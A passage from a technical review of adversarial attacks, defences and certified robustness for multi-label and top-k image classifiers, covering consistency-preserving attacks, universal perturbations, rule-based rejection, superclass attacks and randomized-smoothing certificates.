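Suppose an image has two pixel values, the target loss rises at rates of 1 and 3, and the loss on the other labels rises at rates of 2 and 1. The plain sign step is (1, 1), which raises the target loss by 4 and the other loss by 3. The formula gives (−0.2, 0.4), or (−0.5, 1) after rescaling. This step leaves the other loss unchanged but raises the target loss by 2.5 instead of 4.

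The formula is a shortcut and doesn't always give the best permitted step. If the target rates were 3 and 1 instead, the signs, and therefore the step, would be the same, but it would lower the target loss by 0.5. Such reversals should be much rarer with hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The constraint also applies only to the total loss, so the classifier can still stop predicting "person" if it becomes more confident about enough other labels.

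According to the supplement to *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks*, the attack uses this projection only when the two gradients are strongly opposed, with a cosine of −0.85 or lower on OpenImages. Otherwise, it scales both gradients to the same length before combining them so that the thousands of other labels don't dominate the step.

### How much else the attack changes

The 2024 tests used three classifiers: ML-GCN, a network trained with a loss designed for rare labels (ASL), and ML-Decoder, which uses attention. The results below are for ML-GCN with one target label and a limit of 0.01 on the change to each pixel value, about 2.5 steps out of 255. "Consistent" means the attack hid the target and the output passed the check. "Flipped" is the share of unrelated labels that changed.

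| Attack | VOC, consistent | VOC, flipped | NUS-WIDE, consistent | NUS-WIDE, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 75.5% | 4.9% | 43.5% | 1.5% |
| Target only, others held fixed | 68.9% | 3.0% | 27.4% | 0.4% |
| MLA-LP | 6.7% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Extended set with projection | 99.4% | 2.7% | 95.8% | 0.5% |

MLA-LP, the linear-programming attack, rarely disturbs other labels when it succeeds, but it hid the target on only 56% of VOC pictures and 19% of NUS-WIDE pictures. On the other two classifiers, the new attack's consistent success rate with one target ranged from 85% to 99%.

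With a flip rate of 2.7% across 35 labels, the attack still changes nearly one unrelated label per picture. This is hard to reconcile with a consistency rate of 99.4% unless related labels usually flip together or the consistency check covered only the labels near the target. A narrower check would also help explain why simple attacks passed far more often than in 2022, although the perturbation limit and the optimiser changed too.

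Another experiment on OpenImages with ASL separates the effects of the hierarchy and the projection. All three attacks tested use the extended target set, with a limit of 0.05.

| Treatment of other labels | One target, consistent | One target, flipped | Five targets, consistent | Five targets, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.7% | 0.53% | 82.1% | 0.88% |
| Penalty | 90.9% | 0.30% | 8.8% | 0.02% |
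| Projection | 99.6% | 0.32% | 82.0% | 0.06% |

The extended target set alone gives almost the same consistency as the full attack. The projection mainly reduces side effects, and unlike the penalty it still works with five targets, where it reduces the number of flipped labels from about 84 to about 6. The small percentages are somewhat misleading, because 0.32% of about 9,600 labels is roughly 30 per picture, which an operator could easily notice.

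### One reusable pattern per label

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every picture. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, Mahmood and Elhamifar instead compute universal patterns that hide chosen labels in any picture containing them. Hu and colleagues also use universal patterns, but design them to clear the whole top-k list.

The difficulty is the number of possible target sets. With 25 labels there are already 53,130 sets of five, and training a separate pattern for each would take far too long. Mahmood and Elhamifar train one pattern $u_i$ per label and add up the patterns for the labels they want to hide:

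$$u_\Omega = \sum_{i \in \Omega} u_i.$$

They then clip the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255.

Patterns trained separately don't combine well. Suppose two unrelated patterns each change every pixel value by the full limit. When they are added together, they cancel out at about half of the values because their signs are opposite. At the other half their signs match, but clipping cuts the doubled change back to the limit. If the classifier responds roughly linearly, each pattern therefore keeps only about half of its effect.

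The compositional method trains each pattern in combination with others:

1. For label $k$, it picks a random selection of the other patterns and gives each a random weight between 0 and 1.
2. It adds them to $u_k$, clips the sum and applies it to training pictures that contain label $k$.
3. It updates the patterns to raise the loss on label $k$, with a penalty whenever a label outside the combination switches on or off.

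A pattern trained this way has to hide its label no matter what other patterns the attacker adds. A second version searches for the weights that interfere most with $u_k$ instead of picking them at random. It takes longer to train and succeeded less often on OpenImages.

The next table shows how often each method hid every target label on OpenImages, using the ASL classifier and 100 selected labels. "Trained for each set" means that a separate pattern was trained for each target set. Mahmood and Elhamifar adapted NAG, an earlier method that generates patterns with a neural network, to several labels.

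| Labels to hide | Trained for each set | Sum of separately trained patterns | NAG | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 29.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 89.7% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 96.3% | 0% | 79.9% | 94.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 0% | 84.2% | 95.2% |

The compositional patterns come within about two percentage points of patterns trained for the exact set, although the method never trained on those sets as targets. The supplement to *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) lists 48 hours for one training run over the 100 labels, after which making a pattern for any combination of them requires only addition. Training directly for 100 sets of a single size took 47 hours and covered only those sets.

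The patterns are less precise than perturbations computed for a single picture. With one target, they flipped 8.0% of the other labels on NUS-WIDE and 8.9% on COCO. Even if the COCO figure counts only the 40 labels in the experiment, 8.9% is more than three unintended label changes per picture. A stronger penalty reduced the rate on NUS-WIDE to 6.6%, but success fell from 97.6% to 85.5%. The patterns also need a fairly large limit. With a limit of 0.01, success on NUS-WIDE was only 38.5%.

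How well the patterns transfer between classifiers depends heavily on which classifier they were trained on. On NUS-WIDE, patterns trained on ASL hid one label from ML-Decoder on 90% of the pictures and five labels on 75%. For patterns trained on ML-Decoder and tested on ASL, the rates were 34% and 0%. An attacker without access to the target's weights might do very well or fail completely, depending on the classifier used as a substitute.

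The method treats labels as independent, a limitation described in the supplement with the example of "cat" and "animal". An attacker could hide both labels by also adding the pattern for "animal", but if the picture also shows a dog, the "dog" label would remain without its parent label. No fixed combination of patterns can be consistent for every picture, because the labels that need to change depend on what else is in the picture.

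### Rejecting outputs that break the rules

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues used label consistency as a defense in *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (2020), published in 2022 as *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*. Their system gives no answer when its scores violate known rules by too much.

They write the rules in formal logic and turn each one into a penalty between 0 and 1. For "every cat is an animal", the penalty is $s_{\mathrm{cat}}(1 - s_{\mathrm{animal}})$, where $s$ is a label's score. For "every wheeled vehicle is a bicycle or a motor vehicle", it is

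$$s_{\mathrm{wheeled}}\,(1 - s_{\mathrm{bicycle}})\,(1 - s_{\mathrm{motor}}).$$

Suppose the scores for "wheeled vehicle", "bicycle" and "motor vehicle" are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a penalty of 0.04. If a naive attack lowers "bicycle" to 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.77. If a consistent attack also lowers "wheeled vehicle" to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.09.

The system adds up the penalties and rejects the picture if the total exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 10% of ordinary validation pictures. They can also add the penalties to the training loss, which teaches the classifier to follow the rules even on pictures without labels. Neither step requires adversarial examples.

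Because the system uses scores, it is stricter than one that only checks which labels are on. If an attack lowers "wheeled vehicle" to 0.49 and "bicycle" to 0.45, both labels are off at a threshold of 0.5, but the penalty is still 0.26. An attacker has to push the scores further to avoid rejection.

A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds automatically when A is off, so an attacker could satisfy many such rules by switching every label off. Melacci and colleagues therefore added rules that require at least some labels to be on. They also describe a problem they call pairing, where related labels rise and fall together even on unusual pictures. An attack that turns on "rose" may then turn on "flowers" as well, even if it wasn't designed to keep labels consistent.

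### How rejection held up against informed attackers

Melacci and colleagues tested the system on ANIMALS, which has labels for seven kinds of animal and for features such as hair and hoofs, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. The table shows accuracy on the animals and the 100 classes for a ResNet-50 whose last layers they retrained. The defended version uses the rules both to train the model and to reject inputs. The $\ell_2$ limits were 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100.

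| Attacker's knowledge | ANIMALS, undefended | ANIMALS, defended | CIFAR-100, undefended | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.6% | 93.2% | 59.4% | 56.7% |
| Neither weights nor rules | 51.2% | 98.3% | 48.4% | 60.2% |
| Weights but not rules | 21.9% | 66.6% | 26.4% | 37.8% |
| Weights and rules | 25.6% | 60.7% | 29.0% | 37.6% |

The defended system scores higher under the weakest attack than with no attack because Melacci and colleagues count a rejected picture as correct if it is adversarial and as wrong if it is not. By this measure, a system that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. The 60.7% is therefore not the share of attacked pictures in which the system recognised the animal.

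Access to the weights helped the attacks more than knowledge of the rules did. The third row uses APGD-CE, an improved version of PGD that ignores the rules, and its results are close to those of the attack that includes the penalties in its loss. On another ANIMALS classifier with rejection, where only the last layer was new and training hadn't used the rules, APGD-CE lowered accuracy to 43.3%, compared with 49.8% for the attack that uses the penalties. Melacci and colleagues explain that APGD-CE can make the classifier so confident in the wrong answer that the related labels change to match, which is the pairing problem.

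A targeted version of the same attack, also with access to the weights, left the defended ANIMALS system at 97.3%, so a tester who ran only that version would have wrongly concluded that the system was almost unbreakable.

The last row is probably not the worst case, because the attack that accounts for the rules uses a simpler optimiser than APGD-CE and doesn't restart from several points. In one example, it first changes the prediction from albatross to ostrich, which breaks the rules, and then adjusts the image until the total penalty is below the threshold. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that their attack always avoids rejection if the perturbation is large enough.

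The rules helped more on ANIMALS, where they link each animal to several features, than on CIFAR-100, where they only link classes to their groups. On CIFAR-100, attacked pictures often activated a wrong class together with its matching group. More detailed rules make a contradiction more likely. In tests without access to the weights, removing the rules about mammals or birds made detection worse.

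### Relying on label consistency

A consistency check can catch attackers who ignore relations between labels, and it adds little computation if the classifier already scores all the labels in the rules, but it is a poor basis for a security claim. Melacci and colleagues consider it an open question how easily a real attacker could discover the rules. For everyday objects this is probably easy, since WordNet is public and anyone can guess that a bicycle is a vehicle. Even secret rules would offer limited protection, given how well APGD-CE worked without using them.

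A system that returns only the top k labels must run the check before it shortens the list. With k = 3, the list "bicycle", "person", "boat" has no room for "vehicle", so a check on the list alone would raise an alarm even if the full scores were consistent. A fixed k also makes a consistent attack easier to notice, because the labels that replace "bicycle" and "wheeled vehicle" may be plainly wrong even if they break no rule.

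A fair test of such a check gives the attacker the weights and the rules, and includes strong attacks that ignore the rules. It should report separately how many attacked pictures the system rejects, how many it still labels correctly, and how many ordinary pictures it rejects. Rejecting too many ordinary pictures can make the check unusable. At a rejection rate of 10%, a photo service that receives a million ordinary pictures a day would refuse to label 100,000 of them.

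## Judging defences designed for a single label

Most defences against adversarial examples aim to keep a classifier's first label correct. Anyone who runs a system that returns several labels has to work out how much of this protection carries over. For single-label classifiers, much of the answer can be deduced by logic, but multi-label classifiers need separate tests.

### What a stable first label rules out

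Exclusion, target-set and ordered attacks all have to change a correct first label. A defence that keeps this label first under every perturbation up to a certain size therefore stops all three attacks up to that size, for any k.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack, so the true label was in the top-k list for at least 46% of those altered images, and possibly for all of them. Large evaluations that count only the first label, such as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, also give a minimum for top-k accuracy. Each minimum holds for the attack that the testers ran, and a better attack could lower it.

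The protection doesn't extend to images that the network already misclassifies without an attack. If a network puts the right label first on 75% of ordinary images and somewhere in the top five on 93%, the right label is in second to fifth place on 18% of them. A list is most useful for these images, but keeping the wrong label in first place doesn't help keep the right one in the list.

### What can change below the first label

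Lower-ranked labels can be easy to change even when the first label is stable. Suppose the logits for a picture are 9 for "strawberry", 4 for "apple" and 3.9 for "bowl", and each unit of perturbation lets an attacker close the gap between any two logits by 1. Removing "strawberry" from first place takes a perturbation of 5. Swapping "apple" and "bowl" takes only 0.1, and with k = 2 that swap changes which labels the system returns. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't directly penalise this swap, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the true label.

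Multi-label classifiers differ because their scores can all fall together. If a perturbation lowers the earlier fruit picture's logits of 4, 3 and 1 by 5 each, a single-label classifier gives the same answer as before. The sigmoid scores fall to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.02, so a multi-label system with a threshold of 0.5 returns no labels.

### Labels that flip at different distances

In a multi-label classifier with a threshold, each label has its own boundary and its own distance to it. Suppose that for one photograph "person" flips at a distance of 0.9, "dog" at 0.4 and "car" at 0.15, and that the classifier is linear. The smallest perturbation that succeeds depends on what the attacker wants:

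| Goal | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|
| Change any label | 0.15 |
| Remove "dog" | 0.40 |
| Remove "person" | 0.90 |
| Remove all three, if one direction lowers all the scores | 0.90 |
| Remove all three, if the three gradients are perpendicular | 1.00 |

The complete set of labels is only as robust as its least robust label, "car", which changes at a distance of 0.15. If "person" has the highest score, a test on the top label alone gives 0.9, six times that distance. The average of 0.48 is also misleading, because the set changes well before that.

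Robustness also depends on the labels that are absent from a picture. A COCO classifier makes 80 decisions per picture, and if a perturbation of size 0.1 can add a false "truck", the full set of labels is even less robust. Small error rates per label also add up. If each of the 80 decisions survived an attack on 99% of pictures, independently of the others, all 80 would survive on only 45%.

For a fixed k, an attacker only needs to make the easiest swap between a label in the top-k list and one outside it to change the list.

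### Adversarial training and the top five

Tursynbek and colleagues tested whether adversarial training against top-label attacks also helps against kFool. They ran kFool with k = 5 on ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained on PGD examples with several perturbation sizes. The training helped, as kFool needed larger perturbations to push the true label out of the top five.

Part of this result follows logically. On the undefended ResNet-18, DeepFool changed the top label with an average perturbation of 0.24% of the image's norm, and kFool pushed the original label out of the top five with 0.61%. Pushing that label out of the top five also changes the top label, so it can never take a smaller perturbation. If both attacks come close to the smallest possible perturbations, training that raises DeepFool's average above 0.61% must therefore raise kFool's as well.

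The two distances may not grow at the same rate. If training made the top-label distance ten times as large and the top-5 distance only five times, they would come to 2.4% and about 3.1%. The list would be more robust than before, but its advantage over a single label would have shrunk from a factor of 2.5 to 1.3. To measure what the list adds, a tester should compare the two distances on the same defended network.

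kFool's figures also overstate robustness, by about a factor of two on the undefended ImageNet network, and this factor may be different after adversarial training. The experiment is good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size. Once an attack does beat a trained network's first label, the true label can fall hundreds of places, as Ganeshan and colleagues found.

### Why one perturbation can flip many labels

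Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, measure a classifier's vulnerability by the largest number of labels that one perturbation of limited size can flip. Finding the exact number requires searching through combinations of labels, which quickly becomes infeasible, so they add labels one at a time. Their method favours labels with a small score and a large gradient, since the ratio of the two estimates the distance to the boundary, as in DeepFool. For the photograph above, it would start with "car" and then add "dog". After each addition it attacks all the chosen labels together, and it stops when the perturbation becomes too large.

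With 20 labels, this shortcut builds a set of five using four attacks, while a search that tries every candidate at every step needs 94. On four datasets, the shortcut found about as many labels to flip as the slower search.

A perturbation flips more labels if their boundaries are aligned, as Yang, Han and Zhang (2021), in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, explain. For a linear classifier, let $w_j$ be the weights for label $j$, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the label is true and −1 if it is false. They define

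$$C = \max_{b_1,\dots,b_m \in \{0,1\}} \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\, y_j\, w_j \Big\|_2,$$

where the $b_j$ pick out the labels that the attacker can push in the wrong direction together. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can add at most $C\varepsilon$ to the classifier's total loss. If 20 labels have weight vectors of length 1, $C$ is about 4.5 when the vectors are perpendicular and 20 when all the $y_j w_j$ point the same way.

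Alignment also makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures, for example when it has learned that bicycles often come with riders. Yang and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off, in which the same correlations help both the classifier and the attacker.

### Training multi-label classifiers to resist attacks

Yang and colleagues (2020) trained multi-label classifiers on PGD examples and counted how many labels an attack could still flip. Adversarial training alone changed this number only slightly. Penalising the nuclear norm of the weights (the sum of the weight matrix's singular values) had a much larger effect, and combining the two methods worked best.

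This is weak evidence against adversarial training for multi-label models. The training also had little effect on performance on ordinary data, whereas strong adversarial training of single-label networks usually lowers it clearly. It may have been too mild to have much effect on either robustness or ordinary performance. For the deep networks, Yang and colleagues applied the nuclear-norm penalty only to the last layer, where it did reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

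In the 2021 paper's experiments on VOC 2012, an attack with a budget of 10 flipped an average of 10.8 of the 20 labels on an Inception v3 network without the nuclear-norm penalty and 4.9 with the strongest penalty. A VOC picture has about 1.4 true labels on average, so most of the 10.8 flips must have been the network adding false labels. A test that counted only lost true labels would have missed most of them.

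The penalty may succeed because the nuclear norm falls when the weights shrink, and smaller weights reduce $C$. A low nuclear norm also favours weights that share a few directions, which could make boundaries more aligned. The argument about alignment implies that this would be harmful, but the benefit from smaller weights may outweigh the harm.

Yang and colleagues then propose a penalty that takes both alignment and distance into account. For a classifier with scores $h_j$, it starts from

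$$\phi = \max_{b_1,\dots,b_m \in \{0,1\}} \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\, \frac{\nabla h_j(x)}{h_j(x)} \Big\|_2.$$

In a linear model, the length of each term is 1 divided by the label's distance to its boundary. The distances 0.9, 0.4 and 0.15 give lengths of 1.1, 2.5 and 6.7, so $\phi$ is 7.2 if the terms are perpendicular and 10.3 if they all point the same way. In the perpendicular case, doubling the distance for "car" lowers $\phi$ to 4.3, while doubling it for "person" lowers it only to 7.1. Training with this penalty therefore works mainly on the weakest label. (The version they use in training replaces the denominator so that the penalty also works for labels the classifier gets wrong.)

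The tests used VOC 2012 and Planet, a set of satellite images with 17 labels. The table shows micro F1 scores under attack. Micro F1 combines precision and recall over all label decisions. Without an attack, the undefended networks scored 0.83 on VOC and 0.82 on Planet.

| Training | VOC, budget 0.1 | VOC, budget 1 | Planet, budget 0.1 | Planet, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
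| Nuclear-norm penalty | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Separate penalty for each label | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Joint penalty | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The joint penalty does best throughout, and its lead over separate penalties supports the idea that alignment matters. It is still a modest defence, since on VOC it recovers only about a third of the performance lost to the attack at the smaller budget and a sixth at the larger one.

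The protection also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues measured this loss on Creepware, a dataset of 966 apps rather than images. Their strongest penalty raised the micro F1 score from 0.34 to 0.53 under attack but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.70 without one. The macro F1 score, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, rose from 0.33 to 0.42 under attack but fell from 0.66 to 0.46 without one. As a rough guide, if an operator averages the scores for attacked and ordinary inputs, weighted by their share of all inputs, the penalty improves micro F1 once about a quarter of inputs are attacks, and macro F1 once more than two thirds are.

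Tests of such a defence should include attacks that don't use gradients. The penalty makes gradients smaller, which can hinder a gradient-based attack even if the boundaries have barely moved. A score-based attack such as GSBA$^K$ would help to distinguish smaller gradients from boundaries that have moved substantially. F1 scores depend on which labels are on or off, so a system that returns a fixed number of labels needs a separate test.

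Researchers also use adversarial training on multi-label models for reasons other than security. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) reports that FGSM and PGD training are effective for a classifier that recognises actions in pictures, where several verbs can be true but each training image has only one label. Part of the paper's case for this training is that it smooths decision boundaries, so "effective" doesn't necessarily mean resistant to attack. Other defences address different attacks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), for example, offers a certified defence of multi-label classifiers against adversarial patches, which alter one region of a picture.

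### Ordered attacks and defended networks

Paniagua and colleagues ran the main tests of QuadAttacK on four standard networks, and they did the same for RisingAttacK in 2025. On a defended network, the first label is stable within a certain radius. That radius would limit such attacks, and how much depends on the length of the top-k list.

On the undefended ResNet-50, RisingAttacK's largest pixel change averaged about 2.5/255 at k = 5, 7/255 at k = 20 and 13/255 at k = 30. If the first label is stable up to 8/255, perturbations of the typical size for k = 5 and k = 20 would therefore fail. The typical perturbation for k = 30 is larger than that radius, so a tester would have to run the attack to see whether it still works.

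Paniagua and colleagues suggest directing adversarial training at the pixel patterns that affect the ranking most, but leave this for future work. Computing time would be a major obstacle. At the speed of their ResNet-50 tests with 60 steps, one pass over ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would take 27 days for k = 5 and more than eight months for k = 30. The patterns also depend on the target list, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible lists. For most systems, protecting the first label more strongly is probably a better use of the computing time.

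### Mistakes that cross between groups

Counting every wrong first label as equally bad hides large differences in harm. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, give the example of a self-driving car, which may cause an accident if it mistakes a Persian cat for a minimum-speed sign but does little harm if it mistakes it for a Siamese cat. They group similar classes into superclasses and count an attack as successful only if the first label belongs to the wrong superclass. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) had already defined images misclassified across such groups as "hierarchical adversarial examples".

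Success in a superclass attack does not guarantee success in an exclusion attack, or vice versa. For a cat image, the list "sedan", "Persian cat", "Siamese cat" puts the wrong superclass first but still contains the true label. A list of five other cat breeds excludes the true label but stays within the superclass. Both attacks have to change the first label, so a defence that keeps it stable stops both.

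Kumano and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps within 8/255 on some networks trained ordinarily and others trained adversarially. The table shows how often the first label belonged to the right superclass.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Standard | 26.5% | 43.1% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
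| Superclass | 0% | 26.1% | 0% | 21.5% |

Adversarial training helps against superclass attacks, although it wasn't designed for them. But on CIFAR-100, testing with only the standard attack would overstate the trained network's robustness by 17 percentage points. The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where a superclass has 1.8 classes on average, compared with five on CIFAR-100, so a standard attack is more likely to leave the superclass by chance.

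The strongest version of the attack tries every class outside the superclass as a target. Kumano and colleagues found that trying the classes with the highest logits first makes most of the other targets unnecessary. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, five targets reduced superclass accuracy to 25.7% in seven minutes, while all the targets reduced it to 25.4% in 138 minutes. On ImageNet, the same comparison gave 21.9% in nine minutes and 20.6% in about 25 hours.

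A faster method attacks the whole superclass at once, but an obvious choice of loss, the sum of the cross-entropies of all $n$ classes in the superclass, makes the attack weak and the defence look strong. Kumano and colleagues found that the terms in this sum conflict. For a class in the superclass with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its logit is $np - 1$, so the attack raises the logit of any class in the superclass with a probability above $1/n$. For example, if a superclass has five cat classes and "Persian cat" has a probability of 0.9, its gradient is +3.5, so the attack starts by making the network more confident in the right answer.

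Kumano and colleagues expect their findings to apply to top-k and multi-label attacks as well. But this conflict comes from softmax, where lowering one probability raises others, so it shouldn't arise in a multi-label classifier with sigmoids.

Superclasses can also group classes by how dangerous they are, as Kumano and colleagues mention, instead of by visual similarity. This would often suit a security test better. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly notes that a defender against malware may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. A tester could likewise put "stop sign" in a group of its own and ignore confusion between breeds of dog.

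### What a detector can miss

A detector that checks only the first label misses any attack that leaves that label in place. It would miss a change confined to places two to five of a ranked list. In the photograph with three labels, it would also miss an attack at a distance of 0.15 that removes "car" while "person" stays first. Sun and colleagues show that aggregate accuracy measures do not reliably reveal attacks either.

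In practice, a detector has no unaltered copy of the picture to compare with, but it can make a second version by compressing the picture. Song and colleagues found that saving attacked images as JPEG files somewhat weakened their multi-label attacks, and they presented compression as a simple defence. A detector could also compare the labels before and after compression. It would have to compare all the returned labels, and an attacker who expects the compression could design a perturbation that survives it.

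Another approach is to look for lists that make no sense. The table shows made-up results for a photograph of a Persian cat.

| List after the attack | First label changed | First label's superclass changed | List mixes superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat, Persian cat, tabby cat | Yes | No | No |
| Sedan, Persian cat, Siamese cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sedan, minivan, sports car | Yes | Yes | No |
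| Persian cat, sedan, minivan | No | No | Yes |

Only the check in the last column works without knowing the original answer. It catches a superclass attack that leaves cats lower in the list, but not one that fills the whole list with cars. Paniagua and colleagues (2023) make this argument for ordered attacks but don't test it on a detector.

Such a check would also raise many false alarms, because the top labels for an unaltered picture are often unrelated after the first few places. For Paniagua and colleagues' unaltered picture of a redshank, ResNet-50 ranks five wading birds first and "grey whale" sixth. For an unaltered picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, DeiT-S ranks "shovel" third and "Yorkshire terrier" sixth. A detector that requires all of the top six labels to be related would flag both pictures.

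Monitoring only the superclass avoids some of these false alarms but misses smaller changes. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes attacks on systems that first choose a superclass, such as "vehicle", and then a specific class. One attack stops when the superclass changes. Another changes the specific class but keeps the superclass, so a monitor that checks only the superclass would miss it. This may not matter for a system that only counts traffic, but a toll system that charges lorries more than cars would lose money if lorries were classified as cars.

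## Certifying ranked lists and label sets

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can succeed, which a failed attack cannot prove. The certificates for ranked lists and label sets mostly extend randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and counts the answers. Neil Gong of Duke University co-authored the three main papers, which cover ranked lists, changes to a few pixels, and multi-label outputs.

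### A radius for the top label

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the network's first label for a noisy copy is $i$. The smoothed classifier returns the most likely label. If that label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius of Cohen and colleagues is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

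Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi(1.96)$ is 0.975, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The proof bounds the worst-case effect of a perturbation, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. Label A's probability falls the most when the network outputs A only on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and the cloud moves away from that side. A shift of length $R$ then lowers A's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - R/\sigma)$. By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + R/\sigma)$. Setting the two equal gives the formula. The proof assumes nothing about the network except these probabilities.

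### Why the rivals have to be considered together

In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) use a smoothed classifier that returns the k most probable labels. The true label $l$ drops off this list only if k other labels become more probable than $l$.

A simple certificate would compare $l$ with the k-th strongest rival and ignore the others. This is valid but can be too cautious, because the rivals compete for the same noisy copies. The network gives each copy only one label, so a region of the cloud that helps one rival can't also help another. Jia and colleagues therefore also limit the combined probability of several rivals. Their radius $R$ solves

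$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_l) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{t=1,\dots,k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t}) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $p_{S_t}$ is the combined probability of the $t$ weakest among the k strongest rivals.

The left side is the lowest probability the attack could give the true label. The right side is an upper limit on the probability of the weakest of the k rivals. That probability can't exceed the average of any group of the k rivals, because every rival in the group has at least as high a probability. The equation uses the group that gives the lowest limit. With k = 1 there is only one group, and the equation reduces to the formula for the top label.

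### Two worked examples

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, the true label has a probability of 0.40, and the next two most likely labels have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.10. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.40)$ is −0.253 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.35)$ is −0.385, the top-1 radius is 0.25 × 0.132, or 0.033.

For the top two, the equation gives two candidate radii. Using the weaker rival alone gives 0.25 × (−0.253 + 1.282), or 0.257. Using both rivals, with a combined probability of 0.45, gives 0.155. Both are valid guarantees, so the certified radius is the larger one, 0.257. The stronger rival could easily overtake the true label, but the true label stays in the top two unless both rivals overtake it.

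| Rivals' probabilities | Top-1 radius | Top-2, weaker rival alone | Top-2, both rivals together | Certified top-2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.257 | 0.155 | 0.257 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

In the second row, comparing the true label with one rival at a time gives the same radius for a list of two as for the top label. The joint limit on the rivals' probabilities makes the radius for the list almost a third larger. At a radius of 0.089, the true label still has a probability of at least one third, so the two rivals' probabilities add up to at most two thirds and can't both be higher.

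This argument gives a convenient formula when a tester knows only the true label's probability:

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_l) + \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)\right).$$

The second term is the increase in radius from the longer list. It is zero for k = 1 and $0.97\sigma$ for k = 5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a label that the classifier predicts for exactly half of the noisy copies has a top-1 radius of zero and a top-5 radius of 0.48.

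### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so a tester runs the network on $n$ noisy copies of the image and counts how often it predicts each label. The certificate needs a lower limit for the true label's probability and upper limits for the rivals'. Jia and colleagues compare two ways to get them. The first estimates only the true label's probability and assigns the rest to the rivals. The second estimates a limit for every label and sets the limits so that they all hold at once with 99.9% confidence. The second worked better for small radii and the first for large ones, where the true label has most of the probability.

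With 1,000 classes, 100,000 copies and counts matching the first example, the top-1 radius would fall from 0.033 to about 0.023 and the top-2 radius from 0.257 to about 0.246. With only 1,000 copies, there would be no top-1 certificate, and the top-2 radius would be about 0.14.

The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, a tester can't be sure that the probability is exactly 1, and the top-1 radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. (This casts doubt on one entry in the results of Cohen and colleagues, who list a noise level of 0.5 for a radius of 2.0. The cap for that noise level is 1.9, so they probably used more noise.)

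### What "tight" means

Jia and colleagues prove that their radius is tight, meaning that nobody could certify a larger one from the same probability limits alone. For any perturbation beyond the radius, they construct a classifier that fits those limits and drops the true label from its top k. (The limits have to leave room for such a classifier, so the true label's and the k rivals' may not add up to more than 1, and those for all labels must add up to at least 1.)

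The constructed classifier may be very different from the real network, which could be safe well beyond the certified radius. To certify a larger radius, a tester would need more information about the network. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 survey of networks with built-in guarantees, similarly notes that a model can be hard to fool without being provably so. An image without a certificate therefore isn't necessarily vulnerable.

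### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

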